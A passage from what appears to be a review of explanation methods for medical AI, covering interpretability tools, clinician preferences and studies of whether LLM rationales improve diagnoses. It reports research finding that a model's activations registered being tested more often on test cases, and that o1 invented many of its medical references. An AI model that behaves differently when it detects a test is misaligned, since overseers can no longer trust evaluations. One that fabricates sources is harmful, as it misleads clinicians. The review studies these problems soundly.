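Such a strong push doesn't show how much the feature affects the model's answers in ordinary use. The attempts to remove the bias are more informative about that. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. On real notes, instructing the model worked better than switching off features. The researchers wrote a race into each note and compared the answers for Black and white versions. Switching off all the race features they had found made no difference in three of five tests and very little in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four tests and overcorrected in the fifth.

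For this hospital task, adding one sentence to the prompt fixed the problem better than intervening on the activations. The feature was more useful for discovering what to test. An evaluator who learns that it responds to prison can compare the model's outputs on notes with and without a mention of prison, without further access to the model's internals.

### What a regulator could check

A regulator could test a lender's claim that its model ignores ethnicity if the lender gives access to the model's activations. The regulator could look for a feature that tracks ethnicity and suppress it. If this changes the model's decisions and similar changes to unrelated features do not, the claim is probably false. If the decisions stay the same, that is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because information about ethnicity may be spread over many other features. Ahsan and Wallace suspect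 that this is why their interventions failed on real notes.

Regulators and hospitals also judge models by their behaviour on test cases, which is a poor guide if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations referred to testing more often on test cases than in real conversations, even when the model wrote nothing about testing. They had no direct way to confirm this, but the references became rarer when they made the test cases more realistic.

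*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that an attribution graph can justify "local" trust, meaning trust in one type of diagnosis for one type of case. The graph of the preeclampsia case, for example, gives some reason to trust the model with similar pregnant patients. To approve an assistant for a whole hospital, a regulator would need such evidence for many types of case.

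Medical researchers can use features without asking why a model gave an answer. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted features from models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, using data from 41,628 patients. They found 397 features that predicted later disease. Nearly half of the high-risk features from scans did not consistently appear in the radiologists' reports. Researchers can test these features against patient outcomes at other hospitals, so the labels don't have to describe the model's workings exactly.

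### From hundreds of features to one sentence

A doctor who wants to know why a model gave its advice depends on the label and on what someone left out to shorten the explanation. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) compared diagrams that people and GPT-5 mini made from 15 graphs of a small Google model. A typical graph had about 585 features after the usual trimming. People put an average of 34 of them into about seven named groups, while GPT-5 mini put 208 into about eight. A person can take one to two hours per graph, whereas the automated version costs about 60 cents.

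The names of GPT-5 mini's feature groups were clear enough that another language model could usually tell which features belonged to each group. On arithmetic problems, though, the names were too general to show how the model calculated. The method also ignored how the features influenced one another, which is much of what a graph is meant to show.

Grouping contributions can mislead even when every number is right. Suppose a model has a feature for a blood clot in the lung. A recent operation adds 3 to the feature's input, breathlessness adds 2.5, and a normal oxygen reading subtracts 2.5. If someone combines the last two as "breathing", their total is zero and the group drops out of the diagram. The summary then reads "the model suggested a clot because of the operation". A doctor reading this would not expect the oxygen reading to matter, but without it the feature's input would rise from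 3 to 5.5.

To guard against this, Arora and colleagues group features only if they respond to similar words and push the output in similar directions. With 16 groups, about 0.1% of the feature pairs within a group had opposite effects, compared with 14% to 20% for standard grouping methods. They also score each description by how well a second model can use it to predict the group's behavior. In one graph, predictions from an expert's descriptions of the groups' effects on the output had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real effects, compared with 0.81 for the best of 20 automatic attempts.

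Feature names that fit general text can be wrong for clinical text. Ahsan and Wallace found a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that responded to heart valve replacements in discharge summaries. Even names written for medicine are approximate. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) had Google's MedGemma name features of a chest X-ray model, then use each name to pick out the images that activated the feature. With the best name, "severe pulmonary edema" plus several further details, MedGemma was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to check the names.

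Researchers can measure part of what a short list of features loses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten features preserved up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance. However, the list may omit the information that decides a particular patient's case.

### Descriptions in plain language

Natural language autoencoders, the tool that helped explain the Russian replies, skip the graph. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The score is

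share explained = 1 − average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the real activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' versions for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text failed to capture at least a fifth of the variation.

The text can score well without being true. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to rely on themes more than details, and on claims that recur over several tokens. Readers can check a claim about the prompt by reading it, but checking a claim about what the model was considering takes an experiment. In one experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" in a description of a half-finished poem, rebuilt the activation from the edited description,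 and used the difference to alter the model. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

The describing model may also fill gaps with likely details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the describing model starts as a copy of the model it describes and so shares its assumptions. If both associate a swollen calf with a clot, the description might mention a clot whether or not the activation represented one.

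Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce by having a language model reward true claims (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they did it only briefly at the end. They also tested whether a description could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of their improvements helped much with that. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that such tools were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A doctor who wants to know whether a referral letter changed the model's answer can test this directly by removing the letter and running the model again.

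*Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced a related tool, an oracle that answers questions about a model's activations, such as whether the model had represented heart failure. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that the answers come with no measure of confidence. In their tests on recovering a secret word, the best remedy was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one. This method would suit a list of candidate diagnoses. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can fail to detect particular concepts, so an oracle might answer "no" only because it cannot detect heart failure. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make the answers easier to check by reconstructing the original text from the activation and having a separate model answer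 from that text, which a person can also read.

### Whether doctors should see them

No study appears to have tested whether clinicians make better decisions when shown a mechanistic explanation of a language model's answer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* (November 2026) leaves measuring clinicians' performance to future work.

The closest experiments tested an easier task. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and predicted whether each feature would respond to a given passage. Their combined predictions were right in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers chose the features from the 60 that scored highest for interpretability, so the result shows that experts can understand good descriptions.

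Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked an orthopaedic resident and a medical student to compare pairs of answers to questions about bones, joints and muscles, without showing them any features. The raters preferred the answer with more activity in the matching disease group of features 56% of the time, which could be chance. They did so 76% of the time in the quarter of pairs where activity differed most. Software might use this signal to choose between two drafts, but the signal may partly reflect how much of each answer was about the right part of the body.

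*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, JMIR AI, 2026) proposes showing doctors a model's internal features. In its hypothetical example, the electronic record of a patient with worsening heart failure displays the model's most important features, such as "interstitial edema", in a flowchart or a sentence with a measure of uncertainty. The article reports no experiment. Other researchers have shown that language models contain features for clinical concepts, but nobody has shown that such a display would build justified trust or prevent errors, as Metzger and colleagues hope. They also expect doctors to disagree about labels, since one might call a feature "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina".

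The same article calls sparse autoencoders "post hoc auditing tools" and warns that features cannot establish that a recommendation is safe. Among other medical papers, *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* considers mechanistic interpretability promising but not ready for clinical use, and *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems* adds that the results are hard to communicate to clinicians. As with other explanations of opaque models, an auditor can compare many cases, whereas a doctor would get only a summary of a single answer.

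The argument for still giving doctors some form of explanation is that the work can now be automated. A language model can label a graph for less than a dollar, a task that took two hours in 2025, and plain-language descriptions need no graph. The most promising use at the bedside may be software that lists diagnoses that were active in the model but missing from its answer, as gallbladder disease was in the preeclampsia case. The doctor could check each diagnosis against the patient without having to believe that the list explained the model. A trial would have to show whether the list led to more correct diagnoses or only to more tests.

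## What clinicians and patients ask of an explanation

Researchers have used surveys, interviews and rating exercises to ask clinicians and patients which explanations they would like to see, such as the diagnoses a model considered. The answers help developers decide what to put on a screen, but people can like an explanation that is false or that leads them to a worse decision.

### Guidance before technical detail

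*What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), an early survey, asked intensive care and emergency medicine staff which explanations would help them trust a machine-learning model. It treated explainability as a model's ability to justify its outputs and help clinicians rationalise them. A plausible rationale can do both without reflecting how the model produced those outputs, so the survey could not distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones.

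Some clinicians want to know about the tool more than about any one answer. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about software for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists asked what data the developers had trained it on and how conservative its decisions were. A pathologist who knows that a tool tends to call borderline samples cancer can allow for that without an explanation of each result.

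Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews conducted in the Netherlands in 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their existing routines, and their needs depended on their role and the situation. For example, a developer might report the share of sepsis cases an alarm detects, while a nurse might want to know whether to call a doctor now or repeat the measurements in an hour.

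Eight interviews can show that a need exists, but not how common it is. Clinicians who ask for guidance may also need an explanation, if only to recognise when the guidance doesn't fit the patient. "Give penicillin" is easy to act on, but a nurse who knows that the patient is allergic needs to find out whether the system took the allergy into account.

Clinicians may also want explanations that protect them legally. The Dutch clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support when a system made an error. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) points out that doctors who fear a malpractice suit order extra tests and refer patients to specialists. These doctors might prefer an explanation that looks good in the patient's record, even if it is not faithful.

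### Explanations of the disease and of the model

In November 2026, the news site Bioengineer.org reported on a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients (patient proxies). According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, and the proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones.

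The names of these types are easy to misread because some explanations concern the patient and others the model. Here is how each might look for the patient who became breathless two weeks after a knee operation, together with two further types that researchers often test:

| Type | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Patient | The operation probably led to a blood clot, because the patient has hardly moved since. |
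| Mechanistic, of the disease | Patient | A clot formed in the calf, broke loose and blocked an artery in the lung. |
| Mechanistic, of the model | Model | The operation and the swollen calf activated a feature for clots, and suppressing that feature changed the answer. |
| Counterfactual | Model | Without the swollen calf, the model would have suggested pneumonia. |
| Attribution | Model | The swollen calf contributed most to the answer, followed by the operation. |
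| Rule-based | Model | Whenever a patient has recently had surgery and has a swollen calf, the model suggests a clot. |

Bioengineer.org's summary of the result does not make clear whether the participants valued mechanistic explanations of the disease or of the model. In medicine, "mechanistic" usually refers to a process in the body. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, use it that way when they discuss the view that a claim about what causes a disease needs evidence of a mechanism as well as statistics. The participants probably also meant the disease, since few patients would have any use for a list of the model's features. If so, the finding is not evidence that doctors or patients want attribution graphs. Doctors may still be right to value explanations that help them judge whether a clot is likely, even though these reveal nothing about the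 model.

Mattioli and Pelillo expect physicians to need enough causal detail to justify a treatment, and patients to need a story that connects their symptoms to causes they can understand. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* describes interviews in which physicians said they already adapt their explanations, using test results, examples, images, analogies and emotional appeals depending on the patient and on how far the diagnosis has progressed. Someone who stands in for a patient by reading a scenario at home may want a different explanation from a frightened patient.

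### How 39 clinicians rated three types

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, July 2026) gives more detail about clinicians' ratings. Its participants were nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. The study used a neural network, not a language model, that predicts from 55 kinds of patient data whether someone on an ordinary ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours.

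Participants saw five patients whom the network had classed as high-risk. For each one, they ranked the five measurements that worried them most. They then saw three explanations of the prediction in random order, and could revise their ranking after each:

- The attribution scored each measurement by how far it had moved the prediction, compared with a typical patient's value. In the paper's example, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing raised the risk most.
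- The counterfactual showed that a slower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less oxygen would have taken the patient out of the top 5% for risk.
- The rule listed conditions that would keep the patient in the top 5% almost regardless of the other data: a lactate level above 1.4 and, some five hours later, more than 21% oxygen (the share in ordinary air), a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92.

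Participants also rated their agreement with statements about each explanation, from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly). These are the averages:

| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| The participant understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
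| Changes to the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main form of explanation. The advantage is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of a point on the agreement scale, and every average is below "agree somewhat". When participants rated the three types in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant.

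The study's design also favoured attributions. They covered 5.6 measurements on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other two types of explanation, because the researchers added any measurement that appeared in those two. The task was to rank measurements, so an explanation that scored them came close to supplying an answer.

Brown and colleagues take the changed rankings as a sign that explanations can improve decisions, but they counted every change and had no correct ranking to compare the new rankings with. An expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk, so the study included no false alarms for participants to distrust. Brown and colleagues warn that in other studies, explanations have led to worse decisions when the prediction was wrong.

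Thirty of the 39 participants wanted an attribution to show only the few most important measurements, and 18 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after the exercise than before it, whereas nurses did not change their minds. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians can use explanations to reason about a diagnosis, while nurses more often follow set protocols. The survey took 48 minutes on average, and another 23 people started it without finishing, so the results may leave out the people with the least patience for explanations.

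### What a counterfactual does and does not promise

A counterfactual explanation shows why a system gave one result and not another by identifying a change to the input that would have changed the output. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* gives the example of software that finds a tumour in a mammogram but would not have found it if certain white pixels had been a different colour. The paper suggests that this form suits lay people, who think counterfactually from about the age of two.

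Many changes could alter an output, so the software has to choose among them. Brown and colleagues used a method that looks for the smallest number of measurements to replace. If *x* is the patient's data, *f* the predicted risk and *τ* the threshold for the top 5%, it searches for an altered record *x*′ that

minimises the number of measurements in which *x*′ differs from *x*, subject to *f*(*x*′) < *τ*

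The replacement values come from other patients' records, so each one is realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which audits language models on clinical cases, also requires plausible changes, because clinicians can learn little of use from a diagnosis that changes only after an implausible edit.

Even a realistic counterfactual can mislead someone who reads it as advice, because it only describes how the prediction would change, not how the patient would fare. In Brown and colleagues' example, giving less oxygen was one of the changes that would have lowered the predicted risk. A nurse who turned down the oxygen might well lower the score but could kill the patient. The network probably learned that patients on extra oxygen tend to be sicker, which is true and useful for prediction.

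Counterfactual explanations of a system's output are more directly useful to borrowers than to patients. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people imagine alternatives, gives the example of a bank telling a customer that they would have received a loan if they had asked for $2,000 less. The customer can act on this because the system's output is the decision they want to change. A patient wants to change their health, which the output only estimates. Mattioli and Pelillo hold that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. A counterfactual can justify an intervention only if it is about the patient, such as whether they would recover with a particular drug, and establishing that requires medical evidence.

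The patient proxies' satisfaction with counterfactuals is therefore hard to interpret. They may have liked learning what the diagnosis depended on, or thought they were learning how to get better. Researchers could find out which by asking participants what they would do after seeing the explanation.

A doctor can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Suppose it replies that it would have favoured pneumonia if the patient had a fever and a normal calf. *Beyond Accuracy* separates the ability to name a realistic change that would make a different answer more appropriate from the ability to cite facts that support the current answer. Such a reply might seem to demonstrate both, but a model may be good at one and poor at the other. The reply is still a definite prediction, which the doctor can test by editing those details in the prompt.

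### Satisfied with invented references

In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) examined whether doctors are more satisfied with answers that have better sources. Five physicians at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel each chose five treatment questions from their own work that had led them to consult the medical literature. They put each question to three systems: GPT-4o, the early reasoning model o1, and OpenEvidence, a model built for medicine. They could ask up to ten questions per case before rating the final answer.

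In a second stage, each physician submitted five new cases and received four answers to each, in the same layout and style. Three came from the models and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand. The physicians did not know which was which. They rated their satisfaction by scoring eight statements, on matters such as reliability, relevance and clarity, from 1 to 5.

The median rating of the models' answers was 4 in both stages. A researcher who had not seen the ratings looked up the 1,344 references in the models' answers and found that 298 did not exist. None of OpenEvidence's references were made up, compared with 65% of o1's, but the physicians were no less satisfied with o1. Across all the models' answers, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the references.

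The study assessed the model's references, and Ben Shitrit and colleagues state that they did not evaluate clinical accuracy. A model can recommend the right drug and invent the article that supports it, so the result does not show that doctors were satisfied with wrong answers. However, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), a press release from MedINT, reported that satisfaction did not correlate with "factual accuracy". MedINT sells tools for checking medical sources, and its staff worked on the study.

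The physicians rated the human researchers' answers, whose references all existed, significantly higher for reliability, clarity and new information. The overall medians were the same, but with 25 cases the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about a quarter to half a point, and all the ratings came from five people. The ethics board had also forbidden the physicians to treat patients on the basis of the answers, so they had less reason to look up a reference than they would have had on the ward.

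Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A simpler possibility is that the physicians rated what they could see, and an invented reference looks like a real one until someone searches for it. Ratings are therefore as poor a test of whether references are real as they are of faithfulness.

Patients are less able than clinicians to notice errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment with nearly 800 people in which fluent explanations from a dermatology tool persuaded lay people far more than they persuaded clinicians, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

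### What preferences can decide

Users are the best judges of some parts of the design. Only nurses can say which decision they face when an alarm goes off, and if most clinicians want a short list, they probably won't read a long one. Users' preferences can also show that an explanation gives information nobody is looking for, as a table of performance figures may do for a nurse responding to an alarm.

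Users' preference for a short list doesn't establish that the list contains what drove the prediction. A developer might cut an attribution from ten measurements to three because users prefer it, and so remove the faulty reading that a doctor would have recognized as the basis for the prediction. To prevent this, the developer could first identify which shortened versions still predict how the model responds to changes in the data, then let clinicians choose among those.

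What people value also depends on how researchers ask. The University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports a study that gave American adults scenarios describing different medical AI systems and measured how each attribute affected their choices, instead of asking what mattered to them. Accuracy affected their choices more than any other attribute, including federal regulatory approval and the presence of a clinician. A patient who likes counterfactual explanations might therefore give them up for a more accurate diagnosis.

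If patients want accuracy most, an explanation that doctors like but that makes them miss more diagnoses fails by the patients' standard. Ratings of the explanation cannot detect that failure, so researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers, including some the model gets wrong, and count the clinicians' mistakes with and without the explanation.

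## Whether written rationales improve professionals' decisions

In experiments by several teams, written rationales usually made people follow the model more often, which helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong. There is much less evidence that rationales help people notice the model's mistakes.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The most informative experiments ask a doctor for a diagnosis, show the model's advice, and then ask for a final diagnosis. When doctor and model agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the model. The cases in which one is right and the other wrong give two rates:

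adoption rate = initial errors that the doctor corrects by taking the advice / initial errors on which the advice was right

retention rate = correct diagnoses that the doctor keeps / correct diagnoses that wrong advice contradicted

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. It also describes other measures and finds little research on which are valid. The measures can classify the same case differently. For example, when a doctor starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right, one measure counts this as appropriate reliance, another counts it as "beneficial under-reliance", and the two rates exclude it.

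Suppose a doctor working alone gets 60 of 100 cases right. A model gets 80 right, including 50 of the doctor's 60 and 30 of the 40 the doctor missed. The doctor then sees the model's diagnoses, with or without rationales. Assume that the doctor never changes an answer that the model shares and stays wrong when both are wrong.

| | Bare diagnosis | With a rationale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adopts correct advice after an initial error (30 cases) | 15 (50%) | 24 (80%) |
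| Keeps a correct diagnosis against wrong advice (10 cases) | 8 (80%) | 5 (50%) |
| Final diagnoses that are correct (100 cases) | 73 | 79 |

With the rationales, the doctor follows more of the advice, which raises accuracy by six points. But the rationales do not help the doctor tell good advice from bad, so the doctor also gives up five correct diagnoses instead of two.

With a worse model, the same change in behaviour would do harm. If the model correctly diagnosed only 30 of the 60 cases the doctor gets right alone and 10 of the 40 the doctor gets wrong, the doctor would make 59 correct diagnoses without rationales and 53 with them.

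Experiments have also found the two rates moving in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to a higher adoption rate than explanations that only listed important features, but a lower retention rate than no explanation.

Many studies don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so they can measure only how often people agreed with right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. According to the paper, the results therefore do not establish that the explanations helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

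### Three formats for 101 radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. In this vignette study, each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz instead of treating real patients. Each case consisted of a few lines of text and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

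The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another saw five possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Group | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) |
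|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 24 | | |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first item, 80% for any | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists given step-by-step rationales did 7.2 points better than those given only diagnoses (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points better than those given lists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists judge when to follow or override the model.

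The paper's own data offer little support for this. The radiologists gave no initial diagnosis, so nobody can calculate the adoption and retention rates, but the paper reports how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's. For the lists, a match means that the radiologist's diagnosis was the same as the first item.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
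|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the steps followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the diagnosis alone, which suggests that the steps did not expose the model's mistakes. The steps did much better only in comparison with the lists. The 30.4% figure also depends heavily on four cases, because the model made only four mistakes in this format.

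Radiologists agreed with 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning steps and 90.8% of those that came with sound ones. These figures give no sign that their agreement depended on whether the steps were sound. However, agreeing was the right decision, and some radiologists may have noticed the faulty step and confirmed the diagnosis from the images.

### Where the 7.2 points came from

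The formats also changed the model's diagnoses. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so the radiologists who saw rationales received slightly more accurate advice.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. The 23 radiologists given rationales saw a correct diagnosis 368 times (23 × 16) and agreed with it about 340 times (92.4%). The 24 given only diagnoses saw a correct one 360 times and agreed with it about 320 times (88.9%). Agreement with a correct diagnosis therefore made up about 73.9% of all decisions with rationales and 66.7% without. This 7.2-point gap accounts for the whole advantage, so cases where radiologists rejected a wrong diagnosis and found the right one must have added about equally to both groups' accuracy.

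About 4.5 of the 7.2 points come from the one extra case that the model got right. The other 2.7 come from radiologists agreeing more often with correct diagnoses. The rationales may well have caused those 2.7 points, but they could have done so just by persuading the radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether the model's accuracy explained their result. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with rationales as with bare diagnoses. They then looked only at cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with rationales, 89.6% with bare diagnoses and 95.8% with lists, and the rationales had no significant advantage.

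The researchers point out that this second check excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also provides little evidence about catching errors, because only eight cases seem to have remained and, with accuracy that high, the model was probably right in nearly all of them.

Other adjustments weaken the result too. When the researchers adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage over bare diagnoses shrank to 2.5 points, though length is part of what distinguishes a rationale from a bare answer. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the paper reports an advantage of 7.0 points that was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The paper gives the same figures for a different comparison, so one of the two results may be a mistake.

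A better test would keep the diagnosis constant. Researchers could have the model reason step by step, then show some doctors the whole text and others only its last line. Any difference between the groups would then be due to the rationale.

### Why lists of diagnoses did badly

Doctors routinely work with lists of possible diagnoses, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. They cite research on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People shown a fault tree tend to overlook causes it omits, and the effect seems to grow with the number of branches.

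This could explain the four cases in which none of the five diagnoses was right. In three more, the first diagnosis was wrong but the second was right. If the radiologists had always chosen the second diagnosis in those three, they would have followed a wrong first diagnosis in at most four of the seven cases (57%). They did so at least 63% of the time, so some of them must have chosen the wrong first diagnosis when the second was right.

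The lists worked well when the model was right, and Spitzer and colleagues think they may suit more accurate models. The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so a survey of their preferences would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

### Good rationales for wrong diagnoses

A study published in *Radiology* in August 2026 examined the effect of varying the quality of the rationale. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers interpret 100 chest imaging cases (AuntMinnie, *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*). Each reader worked alone and then with help from one of two models (RT Medical, *Expertise is what separates help from trap*). GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, got 76% of the cases right, while GPT-4o, which had to interpret the images itself, got 27% right.

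Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). For example, if readers would otherwise reject 30% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, the rejection rate would fall to about 25% and the acceptance rate would rise to about 42%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump at the front of her chest. It was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer. The model's rationale described the position of the lump and how it looked on the scan, and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

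The other published example shows the benefit. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had a cough and shortness of breath, and the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Its rationale, which scored 5 out of 5, connected a ring-shaped pattern on the scans with rapidly growing cavities. Three of five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all three changed to the right one.

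The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad rationales, so the odds ratios may partly reflect differences between the cases. A model's rationale for a wrong diagnosis can be convincing when the findings resemble that disease, and readers would often get such a case wrong without help. Every reader who had a model's help also saw its rationales, so the study cannot show whether readers would have done better with the diagnoses alone.

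Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a similar result from an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues. A language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

In the Seoul study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were readers more confident in their own view (0.80). AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports a brain MRI study in which help from a language model improved accuracy most for the least experienced readers and only marginally for expert neuroradiologists. The doctors who benefit most from a model's help may therefore be least able to recognise a bad argument.

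### Factual questions, logic and visual puzzles

Laypeople respond to explanations in much the same way. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with definite answers, along with replies from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether each reply was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made participants rely more on the replies, whether right or wrong. Explanations also made them more confident and less inclined to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake.

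Explanations that contradicted themselves had the opposite effect. Participants relied less on a wrong answer with a contradictory explanation than on a wrong answer with no explanation. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

The best result for rationales comes from a study that used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten questions each, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. Participants saw the model's answer alone or with one of three additions.

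| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Seeing the model's explanations raised participants' accuracy by 24 percentage points over seeing its answers alone. About 16 of those points came from agreeing more often with the model's right answers, and about 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Persuasion alone could not have produced those 8 points, so the explanations do seem to have helped people detect errors here. Participants with explanations also did better than the model, which scored 60%, but they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

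Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. The model was again right 60% of the time. Seeing its answer alone greatly improved people's accuracy, and adding an explanation did not improve it further. Participants who read explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 37.5% of those who saw probabilities, although this difference could be due to chance.

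In a smaller experiment, 27 people solved such puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only once they saw the explanation.

### Image explanations before language models

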